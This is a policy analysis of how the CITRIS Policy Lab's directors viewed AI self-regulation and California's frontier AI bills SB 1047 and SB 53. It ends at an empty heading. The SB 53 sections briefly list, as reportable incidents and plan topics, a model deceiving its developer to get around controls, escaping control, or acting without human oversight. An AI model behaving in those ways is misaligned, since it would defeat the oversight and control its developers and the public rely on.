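# The CITRIS Policy Lab on California's frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53

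## The Lab and its criticism of company self-regulation, 2018 to mid-2024

The CITRIS Policy Lab, renamed CITRIS Tech Policy in 2025, is a technology policy program that opened at the University of California in 2018. It belongs to the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS), a research institute spanning the university's Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. According to CITRIS's *Mission and History*, the institute dates from 2001 and grew out of a state program of science institutes under Governor Gray Davis. CITRIS lists AI among the Lab's subjects, along with online propaganda, broadband access, blockchain, health and the environment.

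The Lab's directors commented on AI regulation while California debated two bills on the most capable AI systems, both written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. He introduced SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on developers, in February 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and then formed a working group of experts on the subject, as PYMNTS reported. SB 53 followed in January 2025. It centers on published safety plans and whistleblower protection, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

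Both bills concern frontier models. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) used "frontier models" to mean the largest and most capable general-purpose AI systems. A statute needs something easier to measure, so both bills define these models chiefly by the computation used to train them. The threshold in both is 10^26 FLOPs, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and 10,000 such chips running at full speed would need about four months.

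### Who speaks for the Lab

Brandie Nonnecke and Camille Crittenden founded the Lab. Nonnecke, who has a doctorate in mass communications and came to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher, became its first director in late 2018. She still held the post in March 2025, when CITRIS's *Policy Lab affiliates review state's AI working report* gave her that title. The program's new name appears in CITRIS announcements from August 2025. Crittenden now directs the program and is also executive director of CITRIS. Nonnecke has moved to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose page *Brandie Nonnecke* lists her as Senior Policy Director. Her statements from 2023 and 2024 are therefore those of a former director and don't commit the program today.

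The Lab has no regulatory power. It influences policy by publishing research and op-eds, holding events and consulting with officials. In a University of California profile of Nonnecke, Karen Vo described how the Lab recruits experts from the four campuses to help draft bills and brief the state legislature and Congress. Nonnecke went to Washington in February 2019 to introduce the Lab to congressional representatives. She returned in November 2023 with other University of California researchers to brief the Senate Commerce Committee, and while there gave direct feedback to the people who had drafted President Biden's executive order on AI.

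Nonnecke's comments on self-regulation all appeared under her own name, with the Lab as her affiliation, and do not necessarily represent a position of the Lab. According to an older CITRIS description, the director guides the research agenda in consultation with two advisory boards, one of faculty and one of outside experts. That process determines what the Lab studies, but it doesn't make a director's comments to a reporter an institutional view. CITRIS itself has sometimes made the distinction less clear. In January 2025 it ran the headline "Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics" over a notice about guidelines that Nonnecke had co-authored.

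Affiliates are less closely tied to the Lab. David Evan Harris, who has testified in the Senate on AI, and Jessica Newman, who directs a separate AI program at Berkeley, appear in CITRIS notices as affiliates. But *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final product of Newsom's working group, lists only Nonnecke under CITRIS. It places Harris at Berkeley's business school and Newman at the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Their opinions are their own, not the Lab's, unless they say otherwise.

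### The White House commitments and Nonnecke's case for them

On July 21, 2023, the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, summarizes them. The companies would have both staff and outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities, and would share information about risks with one another and with governments. They would guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and reward outsiders who reported flaws. They would also mark AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than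 any then on the market, so they did not cover GPT-4 or its contemporaries.

The companies faced no penalty for breaking their commitments. The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

Nonnecke's first comments, in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments* on July 25, were critical. She called it "the elephant in the room" that the United States kept pushing voluntary measures while the European Union was about to pass a comprehensive AI law, and said the companies wanted to help "develop the test by which they will be graded." She was also skeptical because the companies had recently cut their trust and safety teams, which deal with harmful uses of their products.

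Six days later she defended the same commitments in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (Nonnecke, 2023). She granted that they were easy to criticize as weak, vague and late. But she thought that party politics and a laissez-faire economy left little room for AI legislation in the United States, and that the commitments "may well be the strongest possible steps" there.

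Nonnecke first argued that the companies' promises could help the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, which can act against deceptive and unfair business practices. The companies had promised to test their systems and to report publicly on capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations. This would produce many documents that the FTC could use as evidence. On this view, a promise without a penalty still has some legal use, because the FTC can use its existing powers to check a company's conduct against its documents. The FTC had opened an investigation of OpenAI that same month, and Nonnecke had already cited the agency as an effective regulator in the Tech Brew interview.

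Nonnecke also noted that outside researchers and auditors were losing access because companies had cut research budgets and put new prices and query limits on their APIs, the interfaces through which outsiders' programs reach a company's systems. The commitments, by contrast, called for tools for auditors and rewards for people who found vulnerabilities. She also thought that a voluntary approach would be faster than a legal one. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, the court found that a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish information about the political ads they carried compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. A law forcing AI companies to open their data and models to the public could face the same objection and years of litigation.

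The worry is reasonable, but *McManus* is a weaker precedent than the article suggests. The plaintiffs were news publishers, and the appeals court confined its ruling to them. Publication requirements are also the kind of mandate most open to a free speech challenge. Requiring a company to show test results to a regulator in confidence raises a narrower speech question than requiring it to post them publicly.

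The last argument was about secrecy between competitors. AI companies have many of the same risks and vulnerabilities, and Nonnecke expected safety work to go faster if they exchanged what they learned with each other, governments and academics. Four of the seven companies had already set up an industry forum for safety research on frontier models. "I'm not naive," Nonnecke wrote at the end, acknowledging that the companies had strong financial reasons to design evaluations and write reports that made them look good.

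### From promises to required standards

Over the following months, Nonnecke backed proposals that went well beyond voluntary action. In October 2023 she, Anthony Barrett and Newman released a policy brief for American and European policymakers. According to CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards*, they wanted governments to require developers of advanced AI to follow risk management standards. They also wanted models to be sufficiently evaluated before release, and penalties for developers who failed to comply.

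The December article by Barrett and colleagues, with Nonnecke as third author, repeated the call for mandatory standards and for regulators with the authority and resources to enforce them. It appeared shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. The six co-authors took that episode as a sign that any commitment is fragile when it depends on executives' goodwill. They looked to Congress for a remedy and named two federal bills as examples of the approach they wanted.

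This is slightly at odds with the July warning that mandates would get stuck in court. The two are consistent if the warning covers only laws that make companies hand over data and models, not a rule requiring them to meet a testing standard. Nonnecke did not draw that distinction in either article. She may instead have given more weight to legislation as the year went on.

She looked to investors as well as government. In April 2024, in remarks quoted in CITRIS's *TechCrunch* notice, she urged investors to make responsible practice "a critical factor in their investment decisions."

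In July 2024, a year after AI companies made their commitments to the White House, MIT Technology Review asked Nonnecke how the commitments had gone. CITRIS's *Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation* reproduces her answer. She repeated the comparison she had used with Tech Brew, saying the companies were still "essentially writing the exam by which they are evaluated," and said people had to consider whether they were "verifying themselves in a way that is truly rigorous." In the absence of broader federal legislation, she wanted the United States to demand that the companies follow through. SB 1047 was before the California legislature at the time, but she was discussing the commitments, so her remarks are not evidence of her view of the bill.

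### Whether a promise can be useful and still inadequate

Within one week of July 2023, Nonnecke described the commitments as both a poor substitute for law and a game changer. The descriptions differ mostly because she was comparing the commitments first with the European law, which was stronger, and then with what Congress was likely to pass soon. The two views are consistent, since a promise can be better than nothing and still worse than a statute. The companies took a similar position in the text of the commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which said they intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

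Tech Brew reported, in paraphrase, that Nonnecke did not expect much to come from the commitments, which is hard to reconcile with the title of her article. A more serious tension is that her argument about the FTC relies on the companies' documents being informative, while her complaint about the exam gives a reason to doubt that they will be. A company that picks its own tests and writes up its own results also picks the evidence that the agency will later read. The benefits she listed therefore depend on somebody outside the company being able to check what it reports, which the commitments encouraged in places but did not guarantee.

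Later evidence partly supports this. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed by mid-2024, using what each had published by the end of that year. The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for the security of model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

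These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its model weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish. Nonnecke had expected "extensive documentation," but the companies published little on several of the commitments. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody had created a mechanism to monitor what the companies did. The results are somewhat more consistent with her hopes for the industry forum, whose six members were the six highest scorers, each with at least 60%. However, those members were also among the largest developers and had all signed in the first round, so membership may have had little to do with their scores.

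A useful promise could also do harm by taking the place of a law. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis from the AI governance research organization GovAI, left open whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation." Nonnecke's two claims are compatible only if the commitments were a building block. If legislators had treated them as a reason to wait, the commitments would have prolonged the reliance on voluntary measures that she had criticized to Tech Brew.

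In written testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2024, Harris (2024) similarly called the commitments "positive steps. But not enough." He cited competition, writing that TikTok took advantage when Facebook reduced the number of viral videos in users' feeds in 2018. Nonnecke worried that companies would assess themselves too generously, but Harris's point holds even for an honest company, since a rival can profit from its restraint.

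In the 2023 proposals, Nonnecke and her co-authors wanted standards bodies and government to write the standards that companies would be judged against. Companies would have a say but not the final word. Their own draft standards built on the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and drew on feedback from more than 100 people in industry, government, academia and civil society.

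Checking is harder, because the people with the most information about a model work for its developer. Barrett and colleagues faced this problem when they rated GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 against their own guidance. They had only public information, and needed an "Unclear" rating for cases where it was insufficient. Their list of minimum practices includes independent auditing among the possible controls, but they did not specify who would choose and pay the auditor or what the auditor could demand to see.

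If a company broke its commitments, the main recourse was the FTC, whose power over deception covers misstatements. A company that ran a weak safety test and described it accurately would not have deceived anyone. The agency could try to call the practice unfair, but it would have to show substantial harm to consumers, or the likelihood of it, without any agreed standard for an adequate test. The October brief's combination of a required standard and a penalty for missing it would cover that case.

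## SB 1047 and the dispute over safety and innovation, 2024

SB 1047 would have put a safety standard and a penalty into California law. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that those models did not cause or materially enable a "critical harm." That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. It also covered casualties or damage on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime, and other harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

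### What the final bill required

The bill applied to a model only if its training took more than 10^26 FLOPs and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. As computing gets cheaper, a model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. At 10^15 operations a second, 10^26 FLOPs take about 28 million chip-hours, so the bill would not have covered a model just over that threshold if such chips rented for less than about $3.60 an hour. Real chips run below full speed, which makes the break-even price lower. A company that fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, counted as a developer in its own right only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOPs and spent more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation.

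Under SB 1047, a developer had to secure a model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and put a safety plan in place before training began. The plan had to state its requirements precisely enough for a third party to see whether the developer had followed them. It also had to set out a test for critical harm, explain how the test accounted for possible changes to the model after training, and give the conditions for a shutdown. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of the plan, review it every year and publish a copy, redacted only to protect public safety, trade secrets and other confidential information. The attorney general could ask for the full version.

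Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release or use the model. Within 30 days of release, and every year after that, the chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general. The developer also had 72 hours to report safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or a critical failure of controls, that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

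From January 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have received unredacted materials and listed any violations in a report, and the developer would have published a redacted copy. Companies that ran large computing clusters would also have had duties, including checking the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and laid the groundwork for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

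The attorney general would have enforced the safety duties and could have sued for damages, court orders and civil penalties. Penalties would have been capped at 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just above the cost threshold. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its safety plan, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

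### What the amendments changed

The bill had been stricter in the spring. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzed a March version that set no minimum training cost for the models it covered. Before training a model, a developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a hazardous capability, then certify its answer under penalty of perjury. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have issued standards, reviewed the certifications and advised the attorney general on violations.

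Wiener amended the bill substantially on August 15 in response to industry advice. According to Bustamante of the European Audiovisual Observatory, the changes removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury penalty. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, adds that as the bill moved through the legislature, "reasonable care" replaced the stricter-sounding "reasonable assurance" and the state lost some of its power to act before any harm occurred. The final bill replaced the division with a nine-member board that would approve regulations. Anthropic had proposed some of the amendments and afterwards gave the bill measured support.

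The most important change limited when the state could seek civil penalties. By the committee's account, the March version would have let the state fine a developer for negligent safety practices even if nothing had gone wrong. Under the final bill, the violation had to cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill put no such condition on injunctions, so the attorney general could still have gone to court earlier, and a judge could have ordered a developer to hire an auditor or follow its own plan. In this respect it was broader than the March version, which, as the committee described it, allowed injunctions only after harm or in the face of an imminent threat.

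The audit requirement also became stricter. In June the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed requiring third-party audits from 2028, and the final bill moved the date up to 2026. In *California SB 1047*, Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024), the two founders of the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that works on AI safeguards, still thought that industry lobbying had left the bill too weak to police the industry.

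The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, according to the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on August 28, according to the roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024). The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the amended bill required less of developers in most respects.

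### Liability and the comparison with rivals

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made the best-known case against the bill in Fortune on August 6. Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that the original developer would be liable when somebody else misused its model, although no developer can predict every use. The state's chamber of commerce went further. CalChamber (2024) warned that developers could be liable for failing to block any conceivable harmful use, even when a third party had jailbroken the model (got around its safeguards).

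These objections don't fit the final text well. A developer would have violated the bill by failing to take reasonable care, and someone else's misuse would not have been enough to prove that failure. The think tank Brookings called the idea that developers had to guarantee the safety of every possible use one of the most significant false claims about the bill. But Li and CalChamber wrote before the August 15 amendments, when the bill's "reasonable assurance" wording gave their worry somewhat more basis.

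Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, made a better objection in a message attached to an *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto. He expected companies to guess what a court would accept as reasonable and then copy each other, because following common practice would be the safest defense. He argued that new approaches to safety would therefore carry extra legal risk. The bill gave this argument some support, since courts judging reasonable care would have considered how a developer's safety plan compared with those of other developers. But a superior plan would also have counted in a developer's favor, and no single factor was conclusive. The amount of copying would have depended on how courts weighed the factors, which was never tested.

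Supporters answered the complaint about cost by pointing to the companies' existing promises. Senator Wiener's office described the bill as codifying commitments that the largest AI companies had made voluntarily. This is a fair reply to the objection that the work itself was unreasonable, but it does less to answer the objection about liability, since a company may be willing to promise a safety test without wanting to defend the test's quality in court.

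### Open models and university research

Li's second objection concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. She thought a mandatory "kill switch" would discourage programmers from building on a model that its developer might later turn off. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made a similar argument in an August 7 letter to Wiener. She also cited a July federal report that recommended monitoring open models without restricting them for now.

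The final bill defined a full shutdown as stopping training and stopping the models and derivatives "controlled by" the developer. This definition would normally exclude a copy running on a stranger's computer. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made this point in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), a reply to Li that Wiener's office had helped to place. He wrote that the exception existed precisely so that open-source developers could comply.

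The shutdown rule therefore gave little reason to fear for open models, but the duties before release gave more. A developer would have had to consider what others might do to the model after training, and it can't recall weights once they are public. If a test showed that outsiders could cheaply remove a dangerous model's safeguards, the developer might have had to keep the weights private. Bengio accepted that compliance would be demanding for open models much more advanced than those of 2024, but he thought this was justified because releasing a dangerous model is irreversible. The disagreement was partly about how likely such a model was and partly about who should decide whether to release it.

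University researchers worried mainly that the bill would keep companies from releasing some models. According to CalChamber, faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students from seven University of California campuses backed a statement against the bill, as did postdocs and students from Stanford and the University of Southern California. They objected that the bill would discourage open releases and called the forecasting of AI risks unscientific. The first three names on the *Open Letter* were Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia. Gonzalez added that open models are essential to AI safety research. In The Stanford Daily's *Gov. Newsom vetoes AI safety bill*, Russell Wald of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI also expected the bill to hinder safety research at universities, and wanted regulation of the technology's effects instead.

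The bill would rarely have regulated academic researchers directly. Li acknowledged that academic models were below the threshold, but argued that universities might cross it if the country invested more in public research. Even then, a university would have had to spend more than $100 million training one model. Indirect harm is more plausible, because researchers depend on what large companies publish. The size of that harm is hard to estimate without knowing which models the companies would have withheld.

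Academics disagreed about the bill. Stuart Russell of Berkeley joined Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig in supporting it. In their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and stressed that it created no licensing regime. No 2024 comment on SB 1047 by Nonnecke, Crittenden or the Lab has been found. CITRIS lists no Lab news item on the bill from April to December, and its article on a March 7 event that the Lab co-hosted, *Inaugural Tech Policy Summit addresses AI governance, ethical tech*, reports only general remarks by Nonnecke.

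### Whether California should act

Kohler recounts that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed regulating how companies develop models rather than the harm people do with them. OpenAI also argued that risks such as weapons proliferation are national security matters for the federal government. Lofgren thought the bill was premature because the science of AI safety was still in its infancy and the bill relied on federal and industry guidance that did not yet exist. Anthropic, which the bill would also have regulated, believed serious misuse could come within one to three years and doubted that Congress or the market would deal with it.

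Bengio also preferred federal regulation, but he considered state action indispensable while Congress was gridlocked. The Stanford law professor Mark Lemley agreed about the gridlock, but in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* he warned of inconsistent state laws and was not sure that the bill's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Wiener told critics that he would welcome a strong federal law that replaced his own. The federal argument is therefore mostly about what to do until Congress acts, and the answer depends on how soon one expects the dangers to arrive.

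The two camps also disagreed about how the bill compared with foreign law. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, industry and policy groups complained that some of the bill's mandates exceeded those of the European Union's AI Act. TIME reported that the four professors considered European and Chinese rules more restrictive than the bill. Both can be right, since a law can be less restrictive overall and still have a few stricter requirements.

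### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. An override required a two-thirds vote in both houses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that.

Supporters had cited the bill's high thresholds as evidence that it would spare startups, but Newsom used them to argue against it. In his veto letter, quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, he warned that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that regulating only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security." The bill's text partly supports him. Starting in 2027, the state agency could have lowered the computing threshold but not the $100 million minimum, so a dangerous model that cost less would have stayed outside the law. That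 is a reason to cover smaller models too, but it doesn't explain why the largest should have no safety duties.

His other main objection was that the bill ignored how people use AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom shoots down divisive AI safety bill SB 1047* (2024), he complained that it did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A law based on use would suit harms such as a biased hiring decision better than weapons misuse, because a user can ask a general-purpose chatbot for dangerous help without anyone having deployed it in a high-risk setting.

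Newsom asked a group of researchers led by Li to develop guardrails for future legislation. Fortune (2024) noted that she had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her own AI startup had raised $230 million. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of large corporations.

### Would the companies still have graded themselves?

Nonnecke complained in July 2024 that AI companies were writing their own exam. She did not apply this complaint to SB 1047, so the comparison here rests on the bill's text. Bengio made a similar complaint in support of the bill, writing that corporations should not "grade their own homework." Yet he also saw the bill's reliance on developers to assess their own risks as a point in its favor.

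Under SB 1047, developers would still have controlled most of their own evaluation, drafting their own safety plans and choosing their own tests. The state would have issued guidance every year from 2027, but developers would only have had to consider it. The main difference from the White House commitments was that a court could have found a test too weak, since the developer did not set the legal standard of reasonable care. The attorney general would first have had to notice the problem and sue.

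Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have examined a developer's compliance every year and faced fines for knowingly misrepresenting the results. But the developer would have chosen and paid the auditor, and the state's binding rules on auditors' independence were not due until January 2027, a year after the audit requirement began. The bill guaranteed auditors access to unredacted materials but did not explicitly mention access to the model itself, so an auditor might have been able to read the record of a test without being able to rerun it.

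SB 1047 would have given California a clearer way than the FTC had to challenge a company that ran a weak safety test but described it honestly. The state could have asked a court to order a better test before anyone was hurt. But after the August amendments, the company would have faced a civil penalty only if its violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat. This was weaker than the penalties for noncompliance that Nonnecke and her co-authors had proposed in October 2023.

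## SB 53, published safety plans and whistleblowers, 2025

SB 53, Wiener's next bill, started out much smaller than SB 1047. In early 2025, it contained only CalCompute and a section on whistleblowers. The draft on the bill-tracking site LegiPlex would have barred developers from silencing or punishing any employee who reported a "critical risk" or a false statement about how the company managed one. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 before Wiener expanded it in July.

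### From whistleblowers to transparency

The governor's working group published its final report on June 17, after taking public comments on a March draft, as the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) announced. CITRIS had reported in March that Lab affiliates reviewed the draft, which doesn't mean they agreed with it or with a bill based on it. The group endorsed no particular legislation, but it wanted developers to disclose more about their risks and safeguards, outsiders to check those disclosures, and the state to collect reports of dangerous incidents. It also pointed to a gap in whistleblower law, in a passage quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 16 analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Many protections apply only to reports of illegal conduct, but a company that releases a model in breach of its own safety policy may not have broken any law.

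On July 9 Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was turning SB 53 into a transparency bill based on the report. The largest developers would have to publish their safety plans and report the most serious incidents to the state. Wiener described this in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* as codifying the industry's voluntary commitments, much as his office had described SB 1047. A week later he accepted further additions from the committee, including annual third-party audits starting in 2030.

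Most of the September changes weakened the bill. According to *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's later analysis, dated September 11, the amendments dropped the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower section. Instead of publishing their assessments of the risks from models they used internally, developers would send the state confidential summaries. The attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology would advise the legislature on the definition every year.

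A year earlier, Harris had told a Senate hearing that tech lobbyists in Sacramento could make well-intentioned language "meaningless" at the last minute. He was describing his past experience. It is mostly unknown who asked for the September changes to SB 53. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener talked with the trade group TechNet and that Anthropic gave technical assistance, but Wiener's office would not say who had been involved in the amendments.

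TechNet, CalChamber and another trade group still opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, while Anthropic supported it. The committee's list of supporters includes the University of California but not CITRIS or the Lab, and the university's support doesn't show that either of them supported the bill. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

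### Who must publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOPs, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Unlike SB 1047, the law sets no minimum training cost.

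Under the revenue test, a startup with $400 million in revenue could train the most capable model in the world without having to write a safety plan. When it released the model, it would only have to publish basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. It would also have to report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

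CalChamber and its allies attacked this focus on company size, citing the working group's warning that small firms such as China's DeepSeek can build influential and risky models. Newsom had made a similar complaint about SB 1047, and it applies at least as well to SB 53, which he signed. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) expected other major laboratories to cross the computing threshold soon. Singer had been a lead writer of the working group's report.

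A large developer's safety plan must address "catastrophic risk." The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Even a highly damaging cyberattack falls outside the definition if a person directs it with a model's help, unless one of the other two conditions applies.

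The plan must explain how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover models that only the company's own staff use, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. With each new model, the company publishes a summary of its risk assessments and their results. The company may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

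The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company must describe how it approaches each topic and then do what it has described, so a weak test is legal if it matches a weak plan. The company can change the plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The main SB 1047 requirement missing from SB 53 is the duty of reasonable care.

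### Incidents, false statements and penalties

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Trade groups complained that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days, but the law allows it to amend its report later.

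Developers have to report only a few kinds of events. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model that the thieves had not yet used, though SB 1047 could have required such a report. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that the higher bar reduces the burden on companies but may leave governments with less information for preventing future harm.

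The public will see little of what companies do report. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will produce only an anonymized annual summary, starting in 2027.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they are following their safety plans. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt.

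Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest companies. SB 1047's caps started ten times higher, but SB 53 is stricter in one respect, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own safety plan even if nobody was in danger.

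In Nonnecke's terms, a large developer still writes its own exam under SB 53, but the state can now punish it for skipping questions or lying about its score. This is weaker than the mandatory standards she and her co-authors proposed in 2023.

### What the Lab's people said

Crittenden spoke about state regulation on a panel in Sacramento on July 8, the day before Wiener announced the expanded bill. Capitol Weekly's *Special Episode* (2025) has the transcript. The moderator asked whether legislation could ever keep pace with technology. Crittenden agreed that it often falls behind and said people should be "more nimble" in anticipating threats and opportunities. She also called for closer collaboration between policymakers, civil society groups and academia.

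She did not mention SB 53. Her closest reference was to a report that Berkeley and Stanford groups had written in response to "the frontier models legislation." This was probably the working group's report. She cited it as an example of how universities can bring people together and did not discuss its recommendations.

Most of her examples came from a different part of AI policy. She worried about biased algorithms in policing, health care, housing and employment, which she thought might need more attention than the manipulated images that make headlines. SB 53 does little about these harms, but her focus on them isn't evidence that she opposed the bill, since a person can want protection from both everyday discrimination and rare disasters. She also supported some form of auditing for recommendation systems, after describing how Amazon's system had suggested a second product to people who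 were buying a chemical for suicide.

During questions, Mario Guerrero, the University of California's legislative director, asked whether the state should phase in expensive requirements such as audits. Crittenden talked about the university's AI principles and acknowledged that she hadn't exactly answered him. Eight days later the Assembly committee proposed delaying SB 53's audits until 2030, but nothing in the record connects the proposal to Guerrero's question.

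In *California Is Getting its 'AI Act' Together*, Liebert and Harris (2025) called the signed SB 53 "an initial but important effort" to prevent catastrophic misuse and protect whistleblowers. They added that none of California's new technology laws came close to the breadth of the European Union's AI Act. They disputed the claim that regulation slows innovation, arguing that seat belts and speed limits had made driving safer without stopping people from getting where they needed to go. They wrote for the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy project, and CITRIS is not among the four affiliations in Harris's byline. The article covers a year of legislation in a few paragraphs and doesn't discuss the September cuts to the whistleblower section.

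Nonnecke had left the Lab by the time Newsom signed SB 53. She was probably working at Americans for Responsible Innovation by July 2025, since her page there lists an article on the White House's AI Action Plan from the week the plan was released that month. None of the articles listed on the page is about SB 53. She also joined the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency in 2025, according to a biography from NISO, an information standards organization.

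Her new employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, did take a position. In November 2025 it published *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, which names no author. The group called the law a good first step but objected that nobody systematically checks whether companies keep their commitments. It also objected that a company could legally publish a plan admitting that it did almost nothing about catastrophic risk, and that the law doesn't require a company to reduce such a risk even after finding one. This is the group's view, not the Lab's, and it can't be attributed to Nonnecke without further evidence.

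The enacted text supports these objections. However, the group was arguing about a possible federal law, and its worry that Congress would be slow to update such a law matters less in California, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could amend SB 53 fairly easily. The lack of verification is a problem at either level. The group expected that, without audits, enforcement would depend on media reports, the attorney general's suspicions and tips from whistleblowers.

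### Who can blow the whistle

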